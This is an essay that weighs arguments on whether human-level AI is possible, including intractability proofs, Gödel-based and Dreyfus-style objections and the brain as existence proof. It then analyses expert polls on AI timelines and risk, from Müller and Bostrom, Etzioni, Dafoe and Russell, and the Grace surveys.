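Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. If you replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every step still holds, so learning to recognise the objects in the photographs should be intractable. But neural networks learned to do that in 2012. In case ImageNet is an exception, Guerzhoy adds an easier task. The same proof would make it intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

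A puzzle shows how a problem can be hard in general and easy in the cases that matter. A panel has 1,000 switches and a lamp, and somebody has secretly chosen some of the switches. The lamp lights when an odd number of the chosen switches are on, except that one time in four, at random, it does the opposite. You can watch the lamp under as many random settings of the switches as you like, and then you have to predict whether it will light.

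If the secret choice could be any set of switches, there are about 10³⁰¹ possibilities. Worse, a guess that is wrong about just one switch predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online essay about such puzzles, compares them to a game of hot and cold in which nearly all the answers are random. Computer scientists generally believe no fast method exists.

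Now suppose you learn that the person chose only one or two switches. That leaves 500,500 possibilities, and a laptop can check them all against a thousand examples in seconds. The right one will match the lamp about 750 times, and the wrong ones about 500 times each. The lamp works as before, but the general proof of difficulty is no longer useful.

Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, a puzzle in which you choose "true" or "false" for many variables so that a long list of conditions all hold. SAT is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if each condition mentions only two variables. So SAT's NP-hardness doesn't show that a particular SAT puzzle is hard.

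Proteins may be a natural example of a hard problem with easier cases. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the proteins that evolution has kept as "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold may be hopeless, but living things use chains that fold reliably, and the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict those. The post also warns that a learner may need vast amounts of prior work to find the easier cases, which is a reasonable concern for human behaviour too.

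### Can the proof be repaired?

One possible defence is that the proof uses only distributions that a fast program can generate, rather than arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. It excludes some strange cases, but it still allows, for example, behaviour generated by a cryptographic scrambling function, and nobody has shown that people act like that. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing in English mostly write grammatical sentences.

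The authors also argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as the imaginary one, because Ingenia has perfect data and a low standard for success. This would be a good argument if they had only made the problem easier. But letting D be almost anything may have made it much harder, so its difficulty no longer sets a minimum for that of the real problem.

A more interesting defence is that people with enough patience can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, so human behaviour must contain some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the data might include their written steps, which would make learning easier. If a person encrypts a message with a secret key, a machine that never sees the key can't learn to predict the result, but neither could a human onlooker, so this failure wouldn't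 put the machine below human level.

Guerzhoy thinks a successful proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits photographs, and a design that suits human behaviour might exist too. The theorem gives no reason to think nobody will ever find one, though that may turn out to be true.

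The objection seems correct, and it defeats the theorem as a claim about human-level AI. As Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't show that human-level AI *can* be learned from data. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), he gives van Rooij and her colleagues some credit for writing out their argument in full, since he couldn't have found the flaw otherwise.

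### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

An older argument starts from the opposite view of the mind. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed it in two popular books around 1990. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take any set of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that is true but that those rules can't prove. Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

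1. A computer that does mathematics is following some set of mechanical rules.
2. If those rules are consistent, there is a true statement, G, that the computer can't prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer can't, and since this holds for any computer, human minds aren't computers.

The third premise is the weak point. Gödel's theorem shows that if the rules are consistent, then G is true, and the computer can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and it isn't clear how anyone could know this about a program complicated enough to match a human mind.

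People are also bad at judging consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years on a system for the foundations of arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it. If human mathematicians sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs, the rules that describe them may be inconsistent too, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman objected to arguments that assume people are infallible in this way.

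If the argument were sound, it would rule out human-level AI on any ordinary computer, by any method and at any date, at least if human level includes human mathematical insight. This is much stronger than anything van Rooij and her colleagues claim, and it contradicts their starting assumption that thinking is computation. It still wouldn't make human-level AI impossible in the first sense. Penrose thinks the brain may use physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If it does, engineers might one day build a device that uses them too.

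Results like Gödel's do support a more modest conclusion. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no computer program can correctly judge, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. This limits how well anyone could certify human-level AI, but it doesn't rule out building it. Similarly, programmers write software that works even though no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running.

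### Know-how that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who spent most of his career at Berkeley, began attacking AI research in the 1960s, and his best-known book is *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most researchers at the time were trying to write down what people know as facts and rules. Dreyfus thought this could never work, for reasons one could set out like this:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends on practical know-how, such as how close to stand to somebody at a party or which details of a situation matter.
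2. People get this know-how from having a body, caring about things and growing up among other people, and nobody can write all of it down as rules. Any rule needs further rules about when to apply it, and those rules need rules as well.
3. Computers can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts.
4. So computers can't reach human-level intelligence.

This was a strong criticism of the AI research of its time. Programmers who tried to write down common sense kept finding exceptions. Dreyfus's ideas also helped change the mind of Terry Winograd, whose 1986 book appears in the previous section.

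The best objection is to the third premise. A neural network follows explicit rules, but only for multiplying and adding numbers. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a face or for hearing that a remark is sarcastic. The network learns to do these things from examples, much as Dreyfus said that people learn skills from practice. Because learning avoids Dreyfus's problem, a proof that machines can't learn human behaviour would have been very important.

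Dreyfus could still use the second premise to argue that a machine without a body, needs or a childhood will always learn the wrong lessons from its examples. This may be partly right, and it would help explain why it was easier to get machines to write essays than to fold laundry. But language models have learned a surprising amount of social know-how from text alone, so a body seems necessary for less of it than Dreyfus expected. If a body does turn out to be necessary, engineers can give machines one by building robots.

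The original argument, if sound, would rule out achieving human-level AI with the methods of its time or with any foreseeable method that relied on hand-written rules. The version about bodies would rule out achieving it with a program that learned only from text. Neither would show that human-level AI is impossible, and they would affect when it arrives only by making it harder to build.

### The brain as an existence proof

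The main argument on the other side is that brains are made of matter, so some arrangement of matter can produce human intelligence. This argument persuaded Ingrid, the imaginary roboticist, and Stuart Russell's question about arrangements of atoms also relies on it.

The argument needs another step to get from brains to computers. Bishop (2021) describes the usual one, which is that if computers can model the brain well enough, it ought to be possible to program them to act like minds. This step relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Penrose would reject it, and a recent paper also rejects it.

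Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. In their view, people and the processes behind their intelligence are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. One reason they give is that people act in "non-ergodic" environments, where even a very long record of the past may predict the future poorly. Like Marcus and his colleagues, they distrust rising test scores, and add that some test questions have leaked into the training data.

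They may be right that nobody will ever predict what a particular person will do next year, but human-level AI doesn't require this. Weather models can produce realistic spring weather even though meteorologists can't predict the weather on a given day next spring. Similarly, an artificial mind would only have to be as capable as some person, not copy anyone in particular. People also cope with an unpredictable world without a complete model of it, so it's not clear why a machine would need one. The complaint about leaked questions is fair for some tests, but it doesn't apply to new mathematical proofs because there were no existing answers to leak.

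So the existence proof is quite strong evidence that human-level AI is possible in the first sense, but much weaker evidence about the other three. Physicists have known for about a century from the Sun that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but they couldn't learn from it how to build a power station or how long that would take. The brain is a little more helpful, because it runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't have to use much electricity once somebody knows how to make it.

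In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy tries to extend the argument. He reasons that if physical processes on Earth produced people, then either producing them was tractable, or P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds the last option hard to believe. But nobody would exist to ask the question on a planet where it hadn't happened, so our existence is poor evidence about how likely it was. His reasoning is also hard to reconcile with his earlier point about SAT. Evolution produced one species with brains of a limited size, and a single success doesn't show whether a general problem is tractable.

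Children are a better example for his purposes. Each of them learns to behave like a person from a few years of experience, so it must be possible to learn human behaviour. But a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how much of the child's ability evolution supplied. Engineers may need only a better way of learning from data if it supplied little, but if it supplied most, they will have to find a substitute, and they can't infer from the existence of brains how long that will take.

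## Two polls that seemed to disagree: Bostrom's and Etzioni's

In the 2010s, two polls of AI experts led to almost opposite conclusions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom concluded from theirs that experts expect superintelligence within decades and think it could easily go badly. Oren Etzioni, who was also on the Stanford panel, concluded from his that experts don't see superintelligence as a threat. Yet the people who answered the two polls may have had much the same opinions.

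### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire that they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They chose four groups:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress.
- AGI: people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, who thought the field should go back to pursuing general intelligence.
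- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were mostly senior technical researchers.

Bostrom's was the early poll that defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The last three columns show the median year for each probability.

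| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, and people who travel to a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050 as the date for even odds, so without the AGI group the overall date would have been only about ten years later than 2040.

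People who thought the whole subject was silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to answer and called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by pressing 28 people who hadn't replied. Only three answered. The dates they predicted for human-level AI were not later on the whole, but the sample was too small to show much.

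The median respondent also saw a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, though the TOP100 median was 50%. On average, respondents put the chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at 31%. The TOP100 average was 21%, including 8% for an "existential catastrophe". Müller and Bostrom thought this was reason enough to study the impact of superintelligence "before it is too late". They also warned readers to treat the results with caution, since they had set out to measure opinion and not to make well-founded predictions.

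For these later questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Tom Ziemke, a respondent, objected to this in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* because he thought that forcing non-believers to assume HLMI would make their answers hard to interpret. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 20% chance that it would be bad if it did, their overall probability of a bad outcome is 8%, but the published average counts the 20%.

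### How many said "never"

Respondents could tick "never" separately for each of the three probabilities. Of the 170 respondents, two (1.2%) ticked it for 10%, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Müller and Bostrom didn't break these figures down by group, so the paper doesn't show whether the doubters were mostly philosophers or mostly engineers.

The 16.5% of experts who ticked "never" for 90% thought the probability of HLMI would never reach 90%, which is different from thinking HLMI was impossible. Someone who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever being built should give that answer. Only the two people who ticked "never" for 10% came close to calling it impossible.

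Earlier in the survey, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That number is hard to reconcile with the two from the question about dates. Some of these people may have skipped that question. Ziemke complained that the list of approaches had no option for plain doubt, so others may have picked the nearest option when they only doubted that anyone would achieve HLMI.

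The definition also caused problems. J. Mark Bishop answered "never" because he thought machines might match people in separate, tightly specified jobs but couldn't combine the many kinds of understanding needed to do most jobs at once. Another respondent suspected that machines had already met the definition, depending on how one divides work into professions and what "most" means. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should perhaps have defined "most".

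They also left the "never" answers out of the medians. This hardly affects the median date for a 50% chance, since only seven people ticked "never" there. But 28 ticked it for a 90% chance, and counting their answers as later than any date would move that median to somewhat after 2075.

### Two older polls

Müller and Bostrom also looked back at earlier polls, the oldest of which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked how many years it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it's unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

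Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages, but the column adds up to only 62, so the figures are probably numbers of people. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) uses a clearer table from 1973, in which 27% expected such a computer within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The table has no "never" category, so anyone who thought such a computer would never exist would have had to choose the last category or leave the question blank.

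These early AI researchers were fairly cautious, despite their generation's reputation for wild optimism. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that their median answer was 50 years, while most later surveys gave 30 to 40. She adds that people may have rounded up because they had few options, choosing 50 years when they expected 35.

Participants also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it was negligible, most of the rest thought it was substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years. So if mostly the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them thought the machines were more than 20 years away but still considered the risk more than negligible.

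In 2006, the AI@50 conference marked fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting. Participants voted electronically on when machines would first "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) said "never", another 50 said "more than 50 years", and 23 gave an earlier date. This is the most negative result of the polls described here, and it could easily be reported as "four in ten AI experts say human-level AI is impossible".

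There are good reasons to doubt that reading. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's point that many voters were probably students, and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. The question's wording echoes the proposal for the 1956 conference, which Moor (2006) quotes in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*. "Every other aspect" is a very demanding standard, and a machine could do every job in the economy without meeting it.

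Another vote on the same day supports this. Asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a "machine simulation of human thought", only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said "never". On a similar question about the brain's basic operations, 21% did. The three questions aren't equivalent, but many people who said "never" to simulating *every aspect* of intelligence evidently didn't rule out simulating human thought.

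### Etzioni's single question

In September 2016, the month the Stanford report came out, MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Etzioni was annoyed by newspaper stories about killer AI and traced many of them to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's main data on the arrival of human-level AI came from his survey with Müller. Etzioni complained that Bostrom relied on data collected in Greece and gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions.

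Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both. The Greek association supplied only 26 of the 170 replies, and its median date for even odds matched that of the most-cited authors. But Etzioni was right that the sample was a strange mixture, and he found a better one. In March 2016 the AI society AAAI, on his behalf, asked 193 of its fellows, all established researchers, when they thought "we will achieve" superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

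Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. According to AI Impacts, they seem to have chosen from four options:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni added the last two rows and wrote that, for 92.5% of the fellows, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article's subtitle made the stronger claim that few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity".

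He supported this with comments from the fellows. One wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni also mentioned that the best programs scored below 60% on an eighth-grade science test. In 2016 that was decent evidence that superintelligence wasn't imminent, but it is obsolete now that language models solve PhD-level problems.

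The poll is good evidence that leading researchers didn't think superintelligence was imminent. It supports "no threat" only if one also assumes that a danger more than 25 years away isn't worth worrying about now. Etzioni may not have fully believed this. In an interview for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), he said that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. His complaint seems to have been that people treated the risk as urgent.

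### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They first objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. Müller and Bostrom did ask about harm, and by Dafoe and Russell's count, more than half of the TOP100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad.

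This is a fair point, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist, and "on balance bad" covers outcomes far milder than extinction. Müller and Bostrom's results show that some leading researchers saw a serious risk, but can't show how common that view was.

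Dafoe and Russell's second objection was that Etzioni treated "more than 25 years" as a lack of concern. Russell had chosen that option himself in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni was counting one of the best-known critics of complacency about AI as unconcerned. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he had written that his book didn't depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the experts in his own survey put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change.

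Others also expected HLMI to come late but still worried about it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicts HLMI later than AI scientists tend to, but still calls for more research on the risks, on the grounds that making such systems safe will take several decades. If the work takes 30 years and the machines arrive in 40, researchers can wait at most ten years before starting. A distant date is therefore reassuring only if the preparation is quick, and Etzioni gave no reason to think it would be.

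They listed Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky among the people who had warned about the risks without claiming that superintelligence was close. They presumed that many other fellows who answered the poll would also be surprised to be described as seeing no threat. They didn't know how many, however, because the poll had no question about whether fellows saw a threat.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys were "entirely consistent". On timing, this seems right. The median TOP100 answers were even odds of HLMI by 2050 and even odds of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Anyone who held those views in 2016 would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years".

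The "never" answers are harder to reconcile. A quarter of Etzioni's fellows chose "never", but only 4.1% in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought that HLMI would never become as likely as not. Part of the gap must come from the polls asking about different events, since a machine can do most jobs without being much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The many AGI enthusiasts in the earlier survey probably account for some of it too. But the two polls can't rule out that the fellows were simply more sceptical.

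Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016 and apologised for printing the comparison with Trump. He said he and his critics agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He called his own data "unique" and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements. He didn't answer the objection that none of his data were about risk.

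The magazine introduced Dafoe only as a Yale professor, but the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, listed him as a research associate. Readers might have liked to know that, although it doesn't affect his argument.

### Ten researchers and two questionnaires

Russell answered both questionnaires, and wrote in a comment on Müller and Bostrom's that the field "needs to take itself seriously". To show what happens with a whole group, the table gives the beliefs of ten hypothetical researchers who fill in both forms on the same day in March 2016. The "superintelligence" column has the year by which each researcher thinks superintelligence is more likely than not to exist, and the last column has the probability each assigns to HLMI being bad for humanity if somebody built it.

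| Researcher | HLMI 10% | HLMI 50% | HLMI 90% | Superintelligence | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2020 | 2028 | 2040 | 2035 | 30% |
| Ben | 2022 | 2035 | 2055 | 2050 | 25% |
| Chen | 2022 | 2036 | 2060 | 2055 | 10% |
| Dora | 2023 | 2038 | 2070 | 2060 | 20% |
| Emil | 2025 | 2040 | 2070 | 2065 | 5% |
| Fay | 2025 | 2042 | 2080 | 2070 | 20% |
| Gus | 2028 | 2050 | 2085 | 2080 | 30% |
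| Hana | 2030 | 2060 | 2100 | 2100 | 15% |
| Ivan | 2030 | 2065 | never | never | 5% |
| Jo | 2050 | never | never | never | 10% |

The researchers copy the three HLMI columns and the last column onto Müller and Bostrom's form. Without the "never" answers, which Müller and Bostrom also left out, the median dates are 2025, 2040 and 2070. Six of the ten researchers see at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. A newspaper could reasonably print "Experts expect human-level AI by 2040, and most see a serious risk".

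On Etzioni's form, they each give only one answer, based on the superintelligence column. Ana chooses "10–25 years", Ivan and Jo choose "never", and the other seven choose "more than 25 years". The headline could now be "Nine in ten experts say superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Nobody changed their mind between the two forms. Five of the six worried experts in the first headline (Ben, Dora, Fay, Gus and Hana) are also among the nine in the second, so most of the people Etzioni would count as reassuring are worried.

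Readers could also misread Ivan's "never". Suppose he thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving one day. Etzioni's form has no option for that, so Ivan picks "never", and a reader may think he means it's impossible. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but that has the same problem. Eight of the ten imaginary researchers gave a date, but one of them, Hana, might think the chance is only 55%, which is far from inevitable.

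If everybody's last column were zero, all ten would be certain that HLMI would do no harm. The first headline would lose its second half, but every answer to Etzioni's question would stay the same. Those answers would also stay the same if all ten were certain of disaster.

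## Surveys of thousands of AI authors, 2016 to 2023

In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI. The panel included top AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panel's definition of AGI, given in Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, is AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times what a person would cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked the experts how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. Most of them expected it to happen.

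The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at all, and the institute chose the panel, so the panel isn't a sample of AI researchers in general. The best evidence about AI researchers in general comes from the surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. Grace ran another in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, which found that more than half of the researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but that finding doesn't show when they expect human-level AI. The dates below therefore mostly record what researchers thought before the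 recent advances.

### How the surveys work

Grace's team surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whereas Müller and Bostrom chose their groups by hand. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), co-written by Allan Dafoe, who also replied to Etzioni, reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted in 2016 responded, a response rate of 21%. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2023 survey, which expanded to six venues and contacted about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded.

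Each respondent sees only a random subset of the questions. Different groups can therefore answer different versions of the same question, and any large difference between their answers should come from the wording.

Two of these choices matter a lot for human-level AI. Some people estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which is how the surveys define HLMI. Others estimate when people could build machines to do any *job* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call "full automation of labor". Both groups are told to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

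The other choice is the form of the answer. Half the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years until each. The other half get three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and give the probability that it will have happened by then. These are the median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, took from the raw data:

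| Question | What respondents had to give | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20, 50 years |
| Every task | Chance within 10, 20, 40 years | 10%, 30%, 50% |
| Every occupation | Years until 10%, 50%, 90% | 40, 70, 100 years |
| Every occupation | Chance within 10, 20, 50 years | 0%, 2%, 10% |

The first two rows are about the same event. When researchers were asked for a year, the median answer put even odds 20 years away, but when they were asked for a probability, it put even odds 40 years away. This framing effect appeared in all three rounds. The surveys can't confirm the reason, but asking people for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely may lead them to assume it will arrive, while asking for a probability may make them first consider whether it will.

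To combine the responses, Grace and her colleagues plot each person's three answers on a graph of probability against year and draw a smooth rising curve as close to the points as they can. Then, for each year, they average the heights of everyone's curves. Newspapers report the year in which this average reaches 50%.

### Three rounds of results

| Round | Tasks: 10% | Tasks: 50% | Occupations: 10% | Occupations: 50% |
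|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months. The new venues don't explain the 13-year shift, because authors from the two original conferences gave almost the same date in 2023 as everyone else. The framing effect doesn't explain it either, because even the form that produced later dates in 2023 put the 50% date 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

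The occupation dates are less steady. They moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, to 2116. Some of that is probably noise, because only 97 people answered this question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, though the 2023 date is based on 774 answers.

### Every task, but not every job

In 2023, researchers expected machines that can do every task by 2047 and machines that can do every job by 2116. The gap between the two forecasts was more than sixty years in every round of the survey. This makes little sense, because a job consists of tasks. If a machine can do every task a surgeon does, better and more cheaply than the surgeon, it's hard to see what remains of the job for another 69 years. If anything, the jobs should come first, since many difficult tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

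Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to full automation of labor requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Hospitals and regulators move slowly, so this would be a good explanation if the survey had asked when machines will replace all workers. But the survey instructed respondents to ignore adoption and consider only whether somebody could build the machines. Some may have forgotten this by the time they answered, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economic event, although both questions included the same instruction.

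Grace and colleagues mention two other differences. The first is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about jobs could allow for wars or bans. On average, respondents gave an 18.3% chance of HLMI within ten years but only a 6% chance of full automation of labor. If possible disruption explained the whole gap, they would have to think there was about a two in three chance of something stopping AI research within ten years (since 0.33 × 18.3% is about 6%). It's very unlikely that they believed this.

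The second difference is that people answering about jobs first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate would naturally give a later date for *all* jobs.

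This seems closer to the truth, and the 2023 results provide more evidence for it. The combined date for HLMI was earlier than the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers, and for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Solving such a problem is itself a task, so the combined answers imply that machines will do every task before they do this one. Respondents probably picture ordinary tasks when they read "every task", and give a later date when asked about a specific hard one.

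Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, like the tests AI researchers use every day. An occupation involves deciding what to do next, dealing with exceptions and taking responsibility for months of work. J. Mark Bishop made roughly this distinction when he answered "never" in Müller and Bostrom's survey. If many respondents read the questions this way, the question about tasks describes something weaker than human-level AI, and 2047 is earlier than they expected human-level AI to arrive.

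Another question in the survey may help show which date is closer to what researchers believe. It asked how long they had worked in their area and how far it had come towards human-level performance in that time. At a constant rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much nearer to the date for tasks. But an AI researcher's area is usually something like speech recognition, so this estimate has the same problem as "every task".

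Of 20 articles Adamczewski looked at that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks. He prefers to combine both groups' answers in a single curve, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. This prevents people from picking the date they like. But if the two groups had different events in mind, 2073 isn't a forecast of either event.

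### How much room is left for "never"

These are all dates by which something becomes likely, so they don't directly show how many researchers think human-level AI is impossible. Following one answer through the calculation helps show how such researchers are counted.

Suppose a researcher named Lena says that the chance of HLMI is 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 35% within 40 years. Grace and her colleagues use a family of curves called gamma distributions. One of the simplest members of the family fits Lena's answers to within a percentage point:

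P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/93)

Here t is the number of years after 2023. The curve reaches 50% in about 2087 and 56% by 2100, which leaves 44% for "not this century". It reaches 90% in about 2237 and 99.5% after five hundred years.

Lena said nothing about any year after 2063, so the rest of the curve comes from the choice of a gamma curve, which always rises to 100% eventually. If she thinks there's a 65% chance that HLMI is impossible, and that it will otherwise happen by 2063, the calculation still treats her as certain that it will happen one day.

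Lena's colleague Omar answers 5, 20 and 50 years, the medians in the first row of the earlier table. His curve reaches 97% by 2100. The average of his curve and Lena's passes 50% in about 2055 and reaches 77% by 2100. If Lena's curve stayed at 35% after 2063, to match her real opinion, the average would reach only 66% by 2100 and never exceed 67.5%. It would still pass 50% in about 2055, so the 50% date alone doesn't show whether Lena thinks HLMI is slow or impossible.

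They also can't tell that Omar and Lena disagree. Omar thinks HLMI will probably exist by 2043, and Lena thinks it probably won't exist before the late 2080s, if ever, so neither would have said 2055.

The real curves have long tails too. By Adamczewski's figures, the combined curve for tasks reaches 80% only in 2110, so it leaves a bit more than a 20% chance that HLMI doesn't arrive this century. The curve for occupations gives full automation less than a 50% chance this century and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date shows that a fair number of respondents gave full automation very little chance in any period they considered, though it isn't credible as a forecast.

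A few respondents typed "never" or "infinity" into a box meant for a number. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years. One such answer raises an average enormously, so the averages can be used to estimate how many there were. For tasks, 875 people gave usable answers in the form that asks for years. Their average for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, which is what four answers of 100 million would produce. Their average for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one "never", since that would have raised it above 100,000.

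So about four of 875 people, or 0.5%, wrote that HLMI would never become 90% likely, and nobody wrote that it would never become 50% likely. By the same calculation, about four of the roughly 390 people asked about occupations answered "never" for 90%, and three did for 50%.

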